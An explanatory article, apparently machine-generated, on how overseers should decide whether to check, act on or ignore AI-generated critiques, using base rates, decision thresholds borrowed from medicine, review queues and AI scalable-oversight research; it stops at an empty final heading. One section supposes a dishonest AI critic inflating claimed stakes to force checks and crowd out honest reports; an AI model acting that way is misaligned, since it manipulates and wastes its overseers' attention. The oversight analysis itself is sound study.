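# How AI overseers should handle critiques they cannot cheaply verify

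## What a critique is and why checking one can be expensive

A critique is a claim that a particular piece of work, such as a code change, a proof, a scientific paper or a chatbot's answer, contains a particular error. The critic is the person or, increasingly, the language model that writes the critique. The overseer is the person or trusted model that decides whether to check the critique, act on it unchecked, or set it aside. This decision is hard because checking often takes a lot of effort, AI critics now produce critiques faster than people can go through them, and some of those critiques are wrong. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, who can barely keep up.

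### A race condition in the Linux kernel

A case from 2025 shows the three roles. The security researcher Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), he describes giving OpenAI's o3 model about 12,000 lines of the code and asking it to look for use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after handing it back to the system. He ran the same request 100 times.

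One of the outputs described a bug he had not known about. The file-sharing protocol lets a client attach two connections to one session. A thread handling a request on one connection uses a record of the logged-in user. If a log-off request arrives on the other connection, another thread frees that record without waiting for the first thread to finish using it. This is a race condition, meaning the result depends on the order in which the threads act. An attacker who got the timing right could corrupt the kernel's memory and possibly run their own code.

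The critique was correct, and the kernel now has a fix. Heelan, the overseer, had earlier found a similar bug by hand and proposed a repair. When he read o3's report, he realised that his repair left a short gap in which another thread could still reach the freed memory. Some of o3's reports on that earlier bug had already identified the gap, but Heelan doubts he would have read them carefully enough to notice, because there were so many false reports around them. For the new bug, he estimates the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

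Some critiques can be checked without a kernel specialist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". Its code tested whether the file's path started with that name. The critic model flagged that a user could get round the test with a similarly named directory. Any programmer can check this in a minute or two by creating "/safedir2", putting a file in it, and seeing whether the function opens it.

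### Why developers use AI critics

The case for AI critics depends on work being easier to judge than to do. Developers rely on this when they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, since rating an answer is usually quicker and easier than writing an ideal one. McAleese and colleagues expected this advantage to run out as models improve, because even seasoned experts would no longer be able to judge the answers reliably. A critic that points to a suspicious line leaves the overseer with less to check than the whole answer. Researchers call the search for such methods scalable oversight.

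*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a related hypothesis from research on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. The hypothesis is that pointing out the flaw in a false claim may often take less work than establishing that a true claim is true. For example, one counterexample is enough to disprove a false theorem, while confirming a true one requires checking every step of the proof.

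The asymmetry helps much more with correct critiques than with wrong ones. To confirm the race in ksmbd, Heelan needed a single ordering of events that ends in the use of freed memory, and o3's report supplied one. If the report had been wrong, fully refuting it would have required showing that no such ordering exists, because some lock or counter elsewhere in the code rules it out. An overseer who faces a false alarm therefore has to verify sound work, at least on the point in dispute, which the critic was supposed to spare them. Some false alarms are easy to dismiss, such as one that quotes a line that is not in the file, but a plausible one can take more work to dismiss than a correct critique takes to confirm.

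### Four reasons a check can be expensive

Some critiques take a long time to check. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues paid to review code needed a median of about fifty minutes per item, though the items were mostly short snippets with no other files to consult. In a large codebase, the overseer also has to read whatever the critique refers to. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), the Linux developer who blogs as bexelbie counted the findings of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for kernel changes. Findings about how new code breaks existing behaviour averaged 103 words, 39% more than findings about the new code alone, because the critic first has to describe the existing behaviour. Bexelbie thinks these are arguably also the hardest findings for a human reviewer to produce. The critiques that take longest to check may therefore be among the most useful.

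Extra hours do not help an overseer who lacks the relevant knowledge. The contractors in the OpenAI study reported a median of five years' experience with Python, but some did not know the libraries that the code used. The shortage of knowledge is worse for old hardware. In April 2026 the kernel developer Andrew Lunn proposed deleting a number of network drivers for hardware that hardly anyone still uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux may be ending support for older network drivers*, the aim was to stem a surge of AI-driven bug reports about them. In a message to the kernel mailing list, Lunn (2026) guessed that anyone still using such a driver is an enthusiast with the skills to decide whether a bot's report is worth fixing. A deleted driver could come back if one of these users volunteered to maintain it.

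A check may also require an experiment that nobody can run or data that nobody has. Checking a claim about how a thirty-year-old network card behaves under load may require the card itself, and checking a claim that a clinical result was a fluke may require another trial. Race conditions pose a milder version of this problem. If an overseer tries to reproduce one and fails, that proves little, because the ordering of events that triggers the bug might occur once in a million runs. In such cases, more time and expertise won't settle the question, and the overseer has to decide while still uncertain.

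Finally, people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the critique is right. bexelbie (2026) ran into this when trying to compare the false alarms of AI and human reviewers. The obvious definition of a false alarm, a substantial comment that leads to no change in the code, failed because such a comment can increase everyone's confidence in the code or reveal that some other change is needed. Counting every fruitless comment as a burden also failed, because two people who argue over correct code usually both learn from it. If one of them is a machine, only the human can learn, and bexelbie thinks even that is unlikely. If a maintainer then insists on a written answer, the contributor must also defend sound work in public against a program, which bexelbie thinks most people won't put up with.

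Whether a critique counts as correct can depend on the standard used to judge it, as two more cases from Linux show. In 2022 Gabriel Ryan, a researcher at Columbia University, reported a race condition to the maintainer Paul Moore. The race existed, but it appeared to do no serious harm and removing it would have slowed the system down, so Ryan (2022) agreed to mark it as benign. A technically correct alarm about something the organisation accepts is a benign trigger. Ryan's report was correct if judged by whether the code has a race, but a waste of time if judged by whether the code should change. In the second case, by bexelbie's count, a meaningful part of the text in roughly one in five Sashiko reviews describes a bug that predates the contributor's change. The bug may be real, but it is not an error in the change under review. Gushchin (2026), Sashiko's developer, plans to move such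 findings into a separate database for maintainers, and worries that many of them will stay there forever.

### Four outcomes and the base rate

Suppose that, by an agreed standard, each change either has a serious bug or is sound. If a critic flags a change, the critique is correct when the change has a bug and a false alarm when it is sound. If the critic doesn't flag the change, the result is a miss when the change has a bug and a correct silence when it is sound. Precision is the share of the critic's critiques that are right, and recall is the share of real problems that it reports. Research on alarms calls these positive predictive value and hit rate.

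Recall belongs mostly to the critic, but precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common real problems are in the work. Take 1,000 code changes of which 2% have a serious bug, and a critic that catches 90% of the bugs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound changes. There are 20 changes with bugs and the critic flags 18 of them. There are 980 sound changes and it flags 98. Of its 116 critiques, 18 are right, a precision of about 16%. Now give the same critic a batch in which 20% of the changes have a bug:

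| | 2% of changes have a bug | 20% of changes have a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct critiques | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| Misses | 2 | 20 |
| Correct silences | 882 | 720 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 16% | 69% |

The same critic's critiques are mostly wrong in the batch with few bugs but mostly right in the batch with more. When it doesn't flag a change, that is weaker evidence that the change is correct in the batch with more bugs, where about 1 in 37 unflagged changes has a bug, compared with about 1 in 440 in the other batch.

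In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of sound work that the critic wrongly flags, then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

When b is small, the term with f dominates the denominator. In the 2% batch, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 16% to 17%, whereas halving f from 10% to 5% lifts it to 27%. For half of the critiques to be right, f would have to fall below 2%. People often use "false positive rate" both for f, which is 10% in the example, and for the share of critiques that are wrong, which is 84%. A vendor who quotes 10% and a user who complains of 84% could therefore both be correct.

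The classic statement of this argument is Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which is about systems that monitor a computer network's logs for signs of an attack. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the true positives. Most people guess a much higher chance, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

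Axelsson then imagined a small computer site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag at most about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real, so recall has little effect on that share. If it catches every intrusion but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such systems. He predicted that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all, an effect that hospital staff know as alarm fatigue. Axelsson assumed the numbers for this site, but the same arithmetic applies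 to any rare event. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low the false alarm rate needs to be.

An AI critic's precision on a test depends partly on the base rate, the share of the code that has bugs. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in much of their code because, without a known bug to look for, people struggle to judge obscure critiques and to notice what the critic missed. But planting bugs raises the base rate, so a precision figure from such a test set will be too high for ordinary work, in which most changes are sound.

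The table doesn't show that a critic can flag faulty work for the wrong reason, since a critique names a particular error. Before finding the new bug, Heelan had run o3 100 times on a smaller portion of ksmbd that contained the bug he already knew about. It found that bug in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and he counted 28 false reports (the figures add up to 102). All 28 concerned code that did have a serious bug, but not the one they described. An overseer who checked only whether the code was faulty would have scored them as correct. Recchia and colleagues criticise much of the research on scalable oversight for testing whether judges reject flawed solutions but seldom whether they identify the actual flaw.

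### Moving the threshold and improving the critic

Most critics have some confidence threshold for flagging a problem. Suppose the developer of the critic in the example raises it, so that the critic catches 60% of the bugs and wrongly flags 2% of the sound changes. In the 2% batch, it now produces 12 correct critiques and about 20 false alarms. Precision rises from 16% to 38%, but the critic misses 8 bugs instead of 2. Lowering the threshold catches more bugs but reduces precision. Running a critic many times and keeping everything it reports has the same effect. 100 runs of o3 were enough to catch the known ksmbd bug, but they also produced the 28 false reports.

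McAleese and colleagues measured this trade-off. Their system generates many candidate critiques and chooses among them by adding a quality score to a bonus for each passage criticized. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more of the real bugs but also contain more invented ones. Plain-language instructions are a cruder way to adjust the threshold for reporting a bug. Heelan told o3 to prefer reporting nothing over reporting a false bug, and admits he has no idea whether it helped.

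A better critic improves both precision and recall. One that caught 95% of the bugs and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound changes would produce about the same 20 false alarms as the strict setting, but with 19 correct critiques instead of 12. McAleese and colleagues found that their specially trained critic had higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, when both were tested on bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's code. Gushchin writes that making Sashiko more cautious or more adventurous is easy but involves a trade-off, and that the solution seems to be a better model. His team saw a big improvement when they moved from one version of Google's Gemini to the next.

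A better model still needs a threshold, and McAleese and colleagues could not say where theirs should be. Finding out directly would have meant training a separate system at each setting and comparing the results, which was too expensive.

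## Decision theory: when to check, act or ignore

Precision and recall don't measure how bad each mistake is, so they aren't enough to set a critic's threshold or decide what an overseer should do with a particular critique. A 16% chance that a critique is right doesn't justify an hour's work if the alleged error is a clumsy variable name, but it is too high to ignore if the alleged error is a hole in a payment system. In decision theory, the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is found by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

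### The costs of the three options

Let p be the probability that the critique is right, as the overseer judges it before checking. The critic's precision on similar work is a reasonable first estimate. L is the loss from ignoring a correct critique, F is the cost of a needless fix, and c is the cost of a check. Suppose for now that a check always gives the right answer and that fixing a real error costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

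- p × L for ignoring the critique, because ignoring it does harm only if it is right
- (1 − p) × F for acting on it unchecked, because the fix is a waste only if the critique is wrong
- c for checking it, after which the overseer fixes real errors and leaves sound work alone

Checking is cheaper than ignoring if p is above c/L, and cheaper than acting if p is below 1 − c/F. The overseer should therefore check when

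c/L < p < 1 − c/F,

ignore the critique when p is lower, and act on it unchecked when p is higher.

If checks are expensive, no value of p satisfies both conditions. Rearranging them shows that the range exists only if

c < LF / (L + F).

When c is higher than LF/(L + F), the overseer should never check, and only has to compare ignoring with acting. Those two options have the same expected loss when p = F/(L + F), so the overseer should act when p is above that value and ignore the critique when p is below it. A check saves the most at this value of p, because neither unchecked option is better than the other. Both have an expected loss of LF/(L + F) there, so a check can never save more than that.

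The lower threshold doesn't depend on F, and the upper one doesn't depend on L. So an overseer who can't tell whether a bug would cost ten thousand dollars or ten million can still work out how sure they need to be before fixing it without checking, provided a check would be reliable.

### The same thresholds in medicine

The two thresholds come from medicine. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived them in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treats straight away when it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and orders a test when it is in between. In 1975 they had described the single threshold that applies when there is no further test to order, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. That threshold varies a lot between diseases.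 Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) works through a case with the same algebra as the overseer's. A patient may have a blood clot in a deep vein. With a clot, the risk of dying soon is 10% without anticoagulant drugs and 2% with them, so wrongly withholding treatment adds 8 percentage points to the risk of death (L). For a patient without a clot, the drugs carry a 1% risk of fatal bleeding (F). An X-ray of the veins shows for certain whether there is a clot, but it kills 0.2% of patients (c). The doctor should order the X-ray if the probability of a clot is between 0.2/8 = 2.5% and 1 − 0.2/1 = 80%. If no X-ray were available, the doctor should treat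 when that probability is above 1/9, or about 11%.

Habbema then asks how much the answer depends on the estimates. If the doctor knows only that the benefit of treatment is between 5 and 15 times the risk, the 11% threshold could lie anywhere from about 6% to 16%. A doctor who puts the probability of disease at 40% doesn't need a more precise ratio, because 40% is above that whole range. Overseers can use the same test on their guesses about L and F, which will usually be rougher than a doctor's.

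Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) reach the same structure for AI systems in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. They consider a system that scores each AI answer using few resources and can also send it for a reliable check that uses more. They assume that the score is calibrated, so that answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. They prove that the best policy is then to reject answers that score below one threshold, accept those above a second, higher threshold, and send those in between for the reliable check. An overseer faces the same problem when the answer is a critique.

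They also show why calibration isn't enough. Suppose 16% of a critic's critiques are right and it gives every one a score of 16%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help the overseer choose which critiques to check. The scores also need what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, meaning they are often close to 0 or 1. Their algorithm for handling a stream of answers also sends a small random share of the confidently scored answers for checking. It adjusts its thresholds only when it gets the result of a check, so without these random checks it could not detect that answers scored at 95% had started to be wrong.

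### Three examples with different stakes

The table applies the formulas to a trivial comment on code, a bug in a product customers are using, and a flaw in an irreversible release. The dollar amounts are invented. For the release, "acting" means holding it back.

| | Trivial comment | Production bug | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ignoring (L) | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of a needless fix (F) | 20 | 200 | 20,000 |
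| Checking cost (c) | 50 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Most that a check can be worth | 10 | 167 | 19,608 |
| Ignore if p is | below 0.5 | below 0.05 | below 0.002 |
| Check if p is | never | 0.05 to 0.75 | 0.002 to 0.9 |
| Act unchecked if p is | above 0.5 | above 0.75 | above 0.9 |

Checking the trivial comment is never worthwhile, because a check costs more than wrongly accepting or wrongly ignoring the comment. The overseer should accept it if it is probably right and otherwise ignore it. For the production bug, a critique with a 16% chance of being right is close to the point where a check is worth most. Ignoring the critique has an expected cost of $160 and acting on it has an expected cost of $168, while checking it costs $50. For the release, a 1 in 500 chance that the critique is right is enough to justify a $2,000 check.

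The lower threshold also determines when a very noisy critic is worth reading. Heelan's estimate of 1 real bug to 50 false reports means p is about 2%. If all the reports take equally long to check, checking them is worthwhile when the harm from a real bug would be more than about fifty times the effort of one check. That is plausible for a hole in the Linux kernel that lets an attacker run code, but not for most bugs in most programs.

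The overseer has to define p and L so that they don't count the same risk twice. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn that doctors can count the same outcome in both the probability of disease and the harm it does. Overseers can easily make a similar mistake with bugs. Suppose a critique has a 50% chance of being right, and the bug, if real, has a 10% chance of causing a $10,000 outage. Then p is 50%, L is $1,000, and the expected loss from ignoring the critique is $500. An overseer who sets p to the 5% chance of an outage but keeps L at $1,000 gets $50, because they have counted the 10% twice.

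### When the check can be wrong

Most real checks make mistakes. Let s be the check's hit rate, the share of correct critiques that it confirms, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of wrong critiques that it confirms anyway. (In the base-rate formula, f described the critic instead.) An overseer who follows the result of the check then has an expected cost of

c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fF.

The second term is for correct critiques that the check wrongly dismisses, and the third is for needless fixes that it wrongly supports. Setting this equal to the cost of ignoring, and then to the cost of acting, gives the new thresholds:

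lower = (c + fF) / (sL + fF)

upper = ((1 − f)F − c) / ((1 − f)F + (1 − s)L).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the range of p where checking is the best option shrinks from 0.05–0.75 to about 0.08–0.46 for the production bug, and from 0.002–0.9 to about 0.004–0.14 for the release. The release's upper threshold falls so far because the check dismisses 1 in 10 correct critiques, and each of those mistakes loses a million dollars. Above 0.14, holding back the release without checking is cheaper. Raising s to 0.99 moves that threshold back up to 0.57, so when the stakes are high, it can be worth paying a lot more for a slightly more reliable check.

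Trying to reproduce a race condition produces few false alarms but has a low hit rate. Suppose an attempt never confirms a race that isn't there and triggers a real one 30% of the time. If each attempt costs $50 and the stakes are those of the production bug, both thresholds are 1/6, so there is no range of p in which an attempt is worth making unless it can be made cheaper or more likely to succeed.

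de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the same two formulas without c. They warn that a test with a real cost may not be worth doing even when the probability lies between the resulting thresholds. They also describe a study by Boyles and colleagues, who asked doctors what they would do for hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis, and combined the answers with the accuracy of a standard test. For a stable hospital patient, testing made sense when the probability was between 8% and 97%. For an unstable one, the range was 0.08% to 23%. Higher stakes lowered both thresholds, so that doctors should test at much lower probabilities but also stop waiting for tests much sooner.

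People don't always choose as the formulas recommend. Calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis are around a 2–3% chance of disease, but most doctors questioned in the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review said they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about harm from a treatment they gave than about harm from a disease they left untreated. An overseer who feels the same way is using a higher F than the repair bill alone would suggest.

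*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) examines what an AI agent should do with a memory as the stakes grow without limit. The agent can rely on the memory, verify it first, or abstain and take a fixed penalty. If the check is unreliable, the agent should abstain above a certain level of stakes, because even a reassuring result leaves too much expected loss. If the check is perfect, verifying can remain worthwhile however high the stakes are, as long as the penalty for verifying is less than the probability that the memory is correct multiplied by the penalty for abstaining.

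### When a correct critique is expensive to fix

So far, fixing a real error has involved no loss. If the fix causes a loss of R, an overseer who acts on a correct critique, with or without a check, loses R instead of L. The benefit of the fix is therefore L − R, which replaces L in the formulas for a perfect check. The lower threshold becomes c/(L − R), the upper one stays at 1 − c/F, and the threshold for acting when nobody can check becomes F/(L − R + F). Djulbegovic and colleagues write that last threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

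If the production bug costs $200 to fix, the overseer should check when the probability that the critique is correct is at least about 0.06, up from 0.05. If it can't check, it should act when the probability is above 0.2, up from 0.17. These changes are small because the fix is cheap compared with the loss. When the fix costs more than the loss (R > L), a critique can be correct and still not worth acting on, as with the benign race that Ryan reported to the Linux maintainers. If the overseer knows in advance that fixing the race would cost more than leaving it, it has no reason to check whether the race exists.

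### Which critiques a critic should show

The developer of a critic makes a related decision before the overseer sees anything. In December 2025 OpenAI published the rule behind its code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say they want findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

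Call these costs S, V and A. A finding is worth showing if the total is above zero. Since P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct), that means

P(correct) > (V + A) / (S + A),

or, in words, the checking cost plus the false-alarm cost, divided by the saving plus the false-alarm cost. If S is $1,000, V is $50 and A is $200, the critic should be at least 21% confident.

If A is zero, the minimum is V/S, which equals the overseer's lower threshold, c/L. The rule includes V whether or not the finding is correct, so it assumes that someone checks everything the critic shows. A reliable check also prevents needless fixes, so A must stand for other damage, such as irritation and lost trust. If V is greater than S, the minimum exceeds 100% and the critic should stay silent even when it is certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.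 However, the rule omits the option of accepting a finding unchecked, which a developer may be happy to do if the critic offers a one-word correction.

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for precision because users bypass a slow or noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice when they use automated checks to train models that write code, accepting an over-sensitive check in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. No person has to verify each finding during training, so V is close to zero, and no user loses trust, so A is low. Trębacz and colleagues also let developers adjust the balance for each code repository, which makes sense because S and A differ between a bank's payment system and a weekend project.

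#### The cost of crying wolf

A is hard to estimate because much of the damage comes later, when overseers who have seen many false alarms may ignore a correct critique. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates how this effect changes the best threshold for weather warnings. In the standard model, precautions cost C whether or not the storm comes and prevent a loss of L if it does, so forecasters should issue a warning whenever the probability is above C/L. For the villagers in Aesop's fable, the paper sets C at $60 for six people's time and L at $600 for three sheep. Under that model, the boy should cry wolf at any probability above 10%, and up to 90% of his warnings could be false.

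This assumes that the villagers always come. Roulston and Smith instead let the share of people who respond depend on the warning threshold, w. In their simplest case, that share equals w, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and precautions cost almost nothing. The loss that warnings prevent is then proportional to w(1 − w²). Raising w makes people more likely to respond but leaves more storms without a warning. The best compromise is w = 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the standard model would put the threshold near zero. With C/L at 1% and people only mildly put off by false alarms, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% can cut the expected cost by more than half.

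The gain is much smaller when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. People then respond only to near-certain warnings, which are hardly ever issued, so raising the threshold saves less than 5%. Roulston and Smith also chose the link between false alarms and response for illustration, and say the real link is poorly understood. Their result supports adding something to A for lost attention, but it doesn't show how much a developer should add. They point out that forecasters can give the probability and leave the decision to the user, which avoids having to guess how people will react.

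### When there are more critiques than time

The thresholds treat c as fixed, but a maintainer with two hours and forty critiques may not have time to check them all. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms for every million of them. At ten minutes each, those would take one person about a year of full-time work. Many checks that the thresholds justify will then never happen, so the overseer has to decide which to do first.

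A natural rule is to rank critiques by how much expected loss a check would avert per minute. The loss averted isn't p × L, because the overseer could also act without checking. A perfect check averts whichever is smaller, the cost of ignoring or the cost of acting. Take three critiques with the stakes of the production bug:

| Critique | p | Best choice without a check | Loss averted by a check | Minutes to check | Loss averted per minute |
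|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Act | $20 | 10 | $2 |
| B | 0.3 | Act | $140 | 60 | $2.33 |
| C | 0.1 | Ignore | $100 | 10 | $10 |

The overseer should check C first, because C is probably wrong but a quick check could save a lot. Ranking by p, or by p × L, would put A first, but A is so likely to be right that the overseer should just fix the problem, and a check would rarely change that decision.

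Ranking by loss averted per minute can still waste time when checks are long. With 60 minutes available, the overseer would check C and then A, because B no longer fits, and avert $120. Checking only B would avert $140. Choosing the checks that avert the most loss in the time available is a knapsack problem. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note the same limitation in their own ranking rule in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. Their rule multiplies the risk that an AI answer is wrong by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, then divides by the cost of review.

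Park and colleagues tested the rule on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with time to review only 20%. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value caught almost the same number of wrong answers. But about 102 of the errors caught by the review-value ranking could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 for the risk ranking. Part of this difference came from the test's design, which gave numerical errors the highest fixability score of any error type and then counted them as correctable. The test also assumed that every answer would take the same time to review, so it provides little evidence about ranking by minutes. The review-value ranking left out every answer that overstated the scope of a claim, and the errors that remained were more serious on average-weighted measures of harm than under the risk ranking.

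*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how officials could review food-assistance payments in the United States, accounting for the time that reviews take. Under one policy, reviewers checked all AI flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then turned to cases without flags. Under another, they went through every case in order of risk, checking the flags where there were any. For the same staff time, the first policy generally left fewer payment errors uncorrected, but its reviewers never searched the flagged cases for other errors.

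When the queue grows, every minute spent on one critique delays the others, which effectively raises c. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this for people who review AI drafts. A reviewer should look at a draft only if the chance of an error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the value of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly reviewing reduces the remaining risk, and K is the loss if an error gets through. A longer queue raises θ, and therefore the threshold. In one example, a shift towards riskier drafts raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so even careful reviewers let more risky drafts through just when there were more of them. In this model, adding reviewers or reducing the number of drafts would help, but telling reviewers to concentrate harder wouldn't.

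Some overseers won't be able to put a value on L, but they can set a limit on mistakes instead. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI-generated solutions to research problems, where valid solutions are rare and experts have little time. The goal is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones rejected below a cap. An overseer could similarly discard as many wrong critiques as possible while discarding no more than 5% of correct ones. The limit still implies a value for L, because allowing 5% rather than 1% means accepting more missed errors in return for less work.

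### What to do when nobody can check

If no check is possible, under the formula the overseer should act when p is above F/(L + F) and otherwise ignore the critique. The irreversible release should therefore be held back if p is above 2%. In practice, overseers can often find an easier option than a full fix.

Overseers can also wait for the missing evidence. If it will arrive next week, waiting works like a check, and the overseer has to weigh its value against the drawbacks of the delay, including any harm that can build up if the flawed product is already in use. Waiting is of little use if no new evidence is coming. Jarmak adds that somebody has to decide what stops during the wait. If an AI agent keeps working, it may take further steps that depend on the disputed one before the overseer rejects that step. If everything stops, one doubtful case blocks unrelated work. The wait has to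 come before the irreversible step, because after deployment a reviewer can only record what happened.

Another option is a precaution that is easy to undo, such as switching off the suspect feature or releasing it to a few users first. Suppose a limited release costs $1,000 and would prevent 90% of the million-dollar loss. It is worth doing when p is above 1,000/900,000, or about 0.1%. Holding back the release completely becomes cheaper only when p is above about 16%. Between those values, the overseer can protect against most of the loss without finding out whether the critique is right.

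An overseer who can't check a critique fully may still be able to check part of it. If the critique alleges a race condition, the overseer may be unable to rule out every ordering of events but can still confirm that the quoted lines exist and that two threads can reach them. The first few minutes of checking often reveal the most. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one item in a draft caught 32% of the drafts that contained an error, three lookups caught 48%, and nine caught them all. When the reviewer could choose, it almost always made no lookups or all nine. With errors in 5% of drafts, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping the check lost an expected 30. A single lookup would have beaten both, the full check by about four minutes. Overseers using the three-option model can fall into the same habit if c always stands for a complete check. They can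 instead treat a quick look as a separate check with its own c, s and f, then recalculate p and decide whether to go on.

### Can a critic force a check by claiming enormous stakes?

As L grows, the lower threshold, c/L, falls, so a smaller chance that the critique is right justifies a check. If a critic says that a bug could destroy a trillion dollars and a check costs $2,000, the overseer should check unless that chance is below two in a billion. Hardly anyone can be that confident that a critique is wrong, so it seems a critic could get any critique checked by exaggerating the consequences.

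The critic could do even more if the check is unreliable. Suppose the check in the release example is right 90% of the time, whether or not the critique is correct, and the critique has only a 0.1% chance of being correct. Once the claimed loss is above about $160 million, the expected loss from releasing is too high even if the check finds no problem, so the cheapest option is to hold back the release without checking.

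Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with a vast reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth makes handing over the wallet look like a good deal.

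The most practical reply is that L should be the overseer's own estimate, not the critic's. A critic who reports an error often also claims what damage it would do, and that claim can be wrong too. A program that formats dates on a restaurant's website cannot lose a trillion dollars, whatever the critic says. For most software, the data and money that the program can reach limit the loss. This answers the objection in ordinary cases, but only if the overseer knows the system well enough to estimate that limit without relying on the critic.

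It also seems reasonable to believe a claim less as its stakes get higher. If a claim of ten times the loss is less than a tenth as likely to be true, exaggeration makes the expected loss smaller. Yudkowsky's original point was that the probability may not fall this fast under common formal theories of probability, because they give higher probabilities to hypotheses with short descriptions, and a few symbols can describe an unimaginably large number. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to how many people would depend on one person's decision if the claim were true. According to the Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could lead people to dismiss such claims even when the evidence made them probable enough to take seriously. Such claims can be true. An overseer of a widely used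 encryption library, for example, makes decisions that affect millions of people.

Someone might instead commit in advance to ignoring all such claims. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that this works when the mugger makes a threat, because threatening a person who never gives in is pointless. It doesn't work on Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. A critique differs from both because the critic usually doesn't control the harm it describes. Ignoring dramatic critiques may discourage exaggeration, but it won't make a real bug less dangerous.

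A better policy is to track how often a critic's dramatic claims turn out to be right. If a critic has labelled 2,000 bugs as catastrophic and one of them was, p for its next such claim is about 0.05%, which is below the threshold for checking even the million-dollar release. A critic that exaggerates therefore loses credibility on the claims that matter most. The overseer can also set aside a fixed amount of time for claims with very high stakes and compare them only with each other. This limits how much time a dishonest critic can waste, although that critic's claims can still crowd out honest ones. Neither policy works well for a new critic or for a kind of disaster that has never happened, because there is no record to use.

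*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows why dismissing every extreme claim would be too simple a rule. Its mugger asks Pascal for a pint of beer and, instead of claiming magical powers, appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and tiny but realistic chances that everyday actions affect it. A critic could likewise be honest and well informed when it says that an error has a very small chance of doing enormous harm. If the overseer's own estimate of L agrees, the low threshold is correct and the overseer should check. The objection is a good reason not to take L from the critic, but it doesn't justify ignoring small chances of huge losses.

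## Theory of incentives: rewarding a critic for honest confidence

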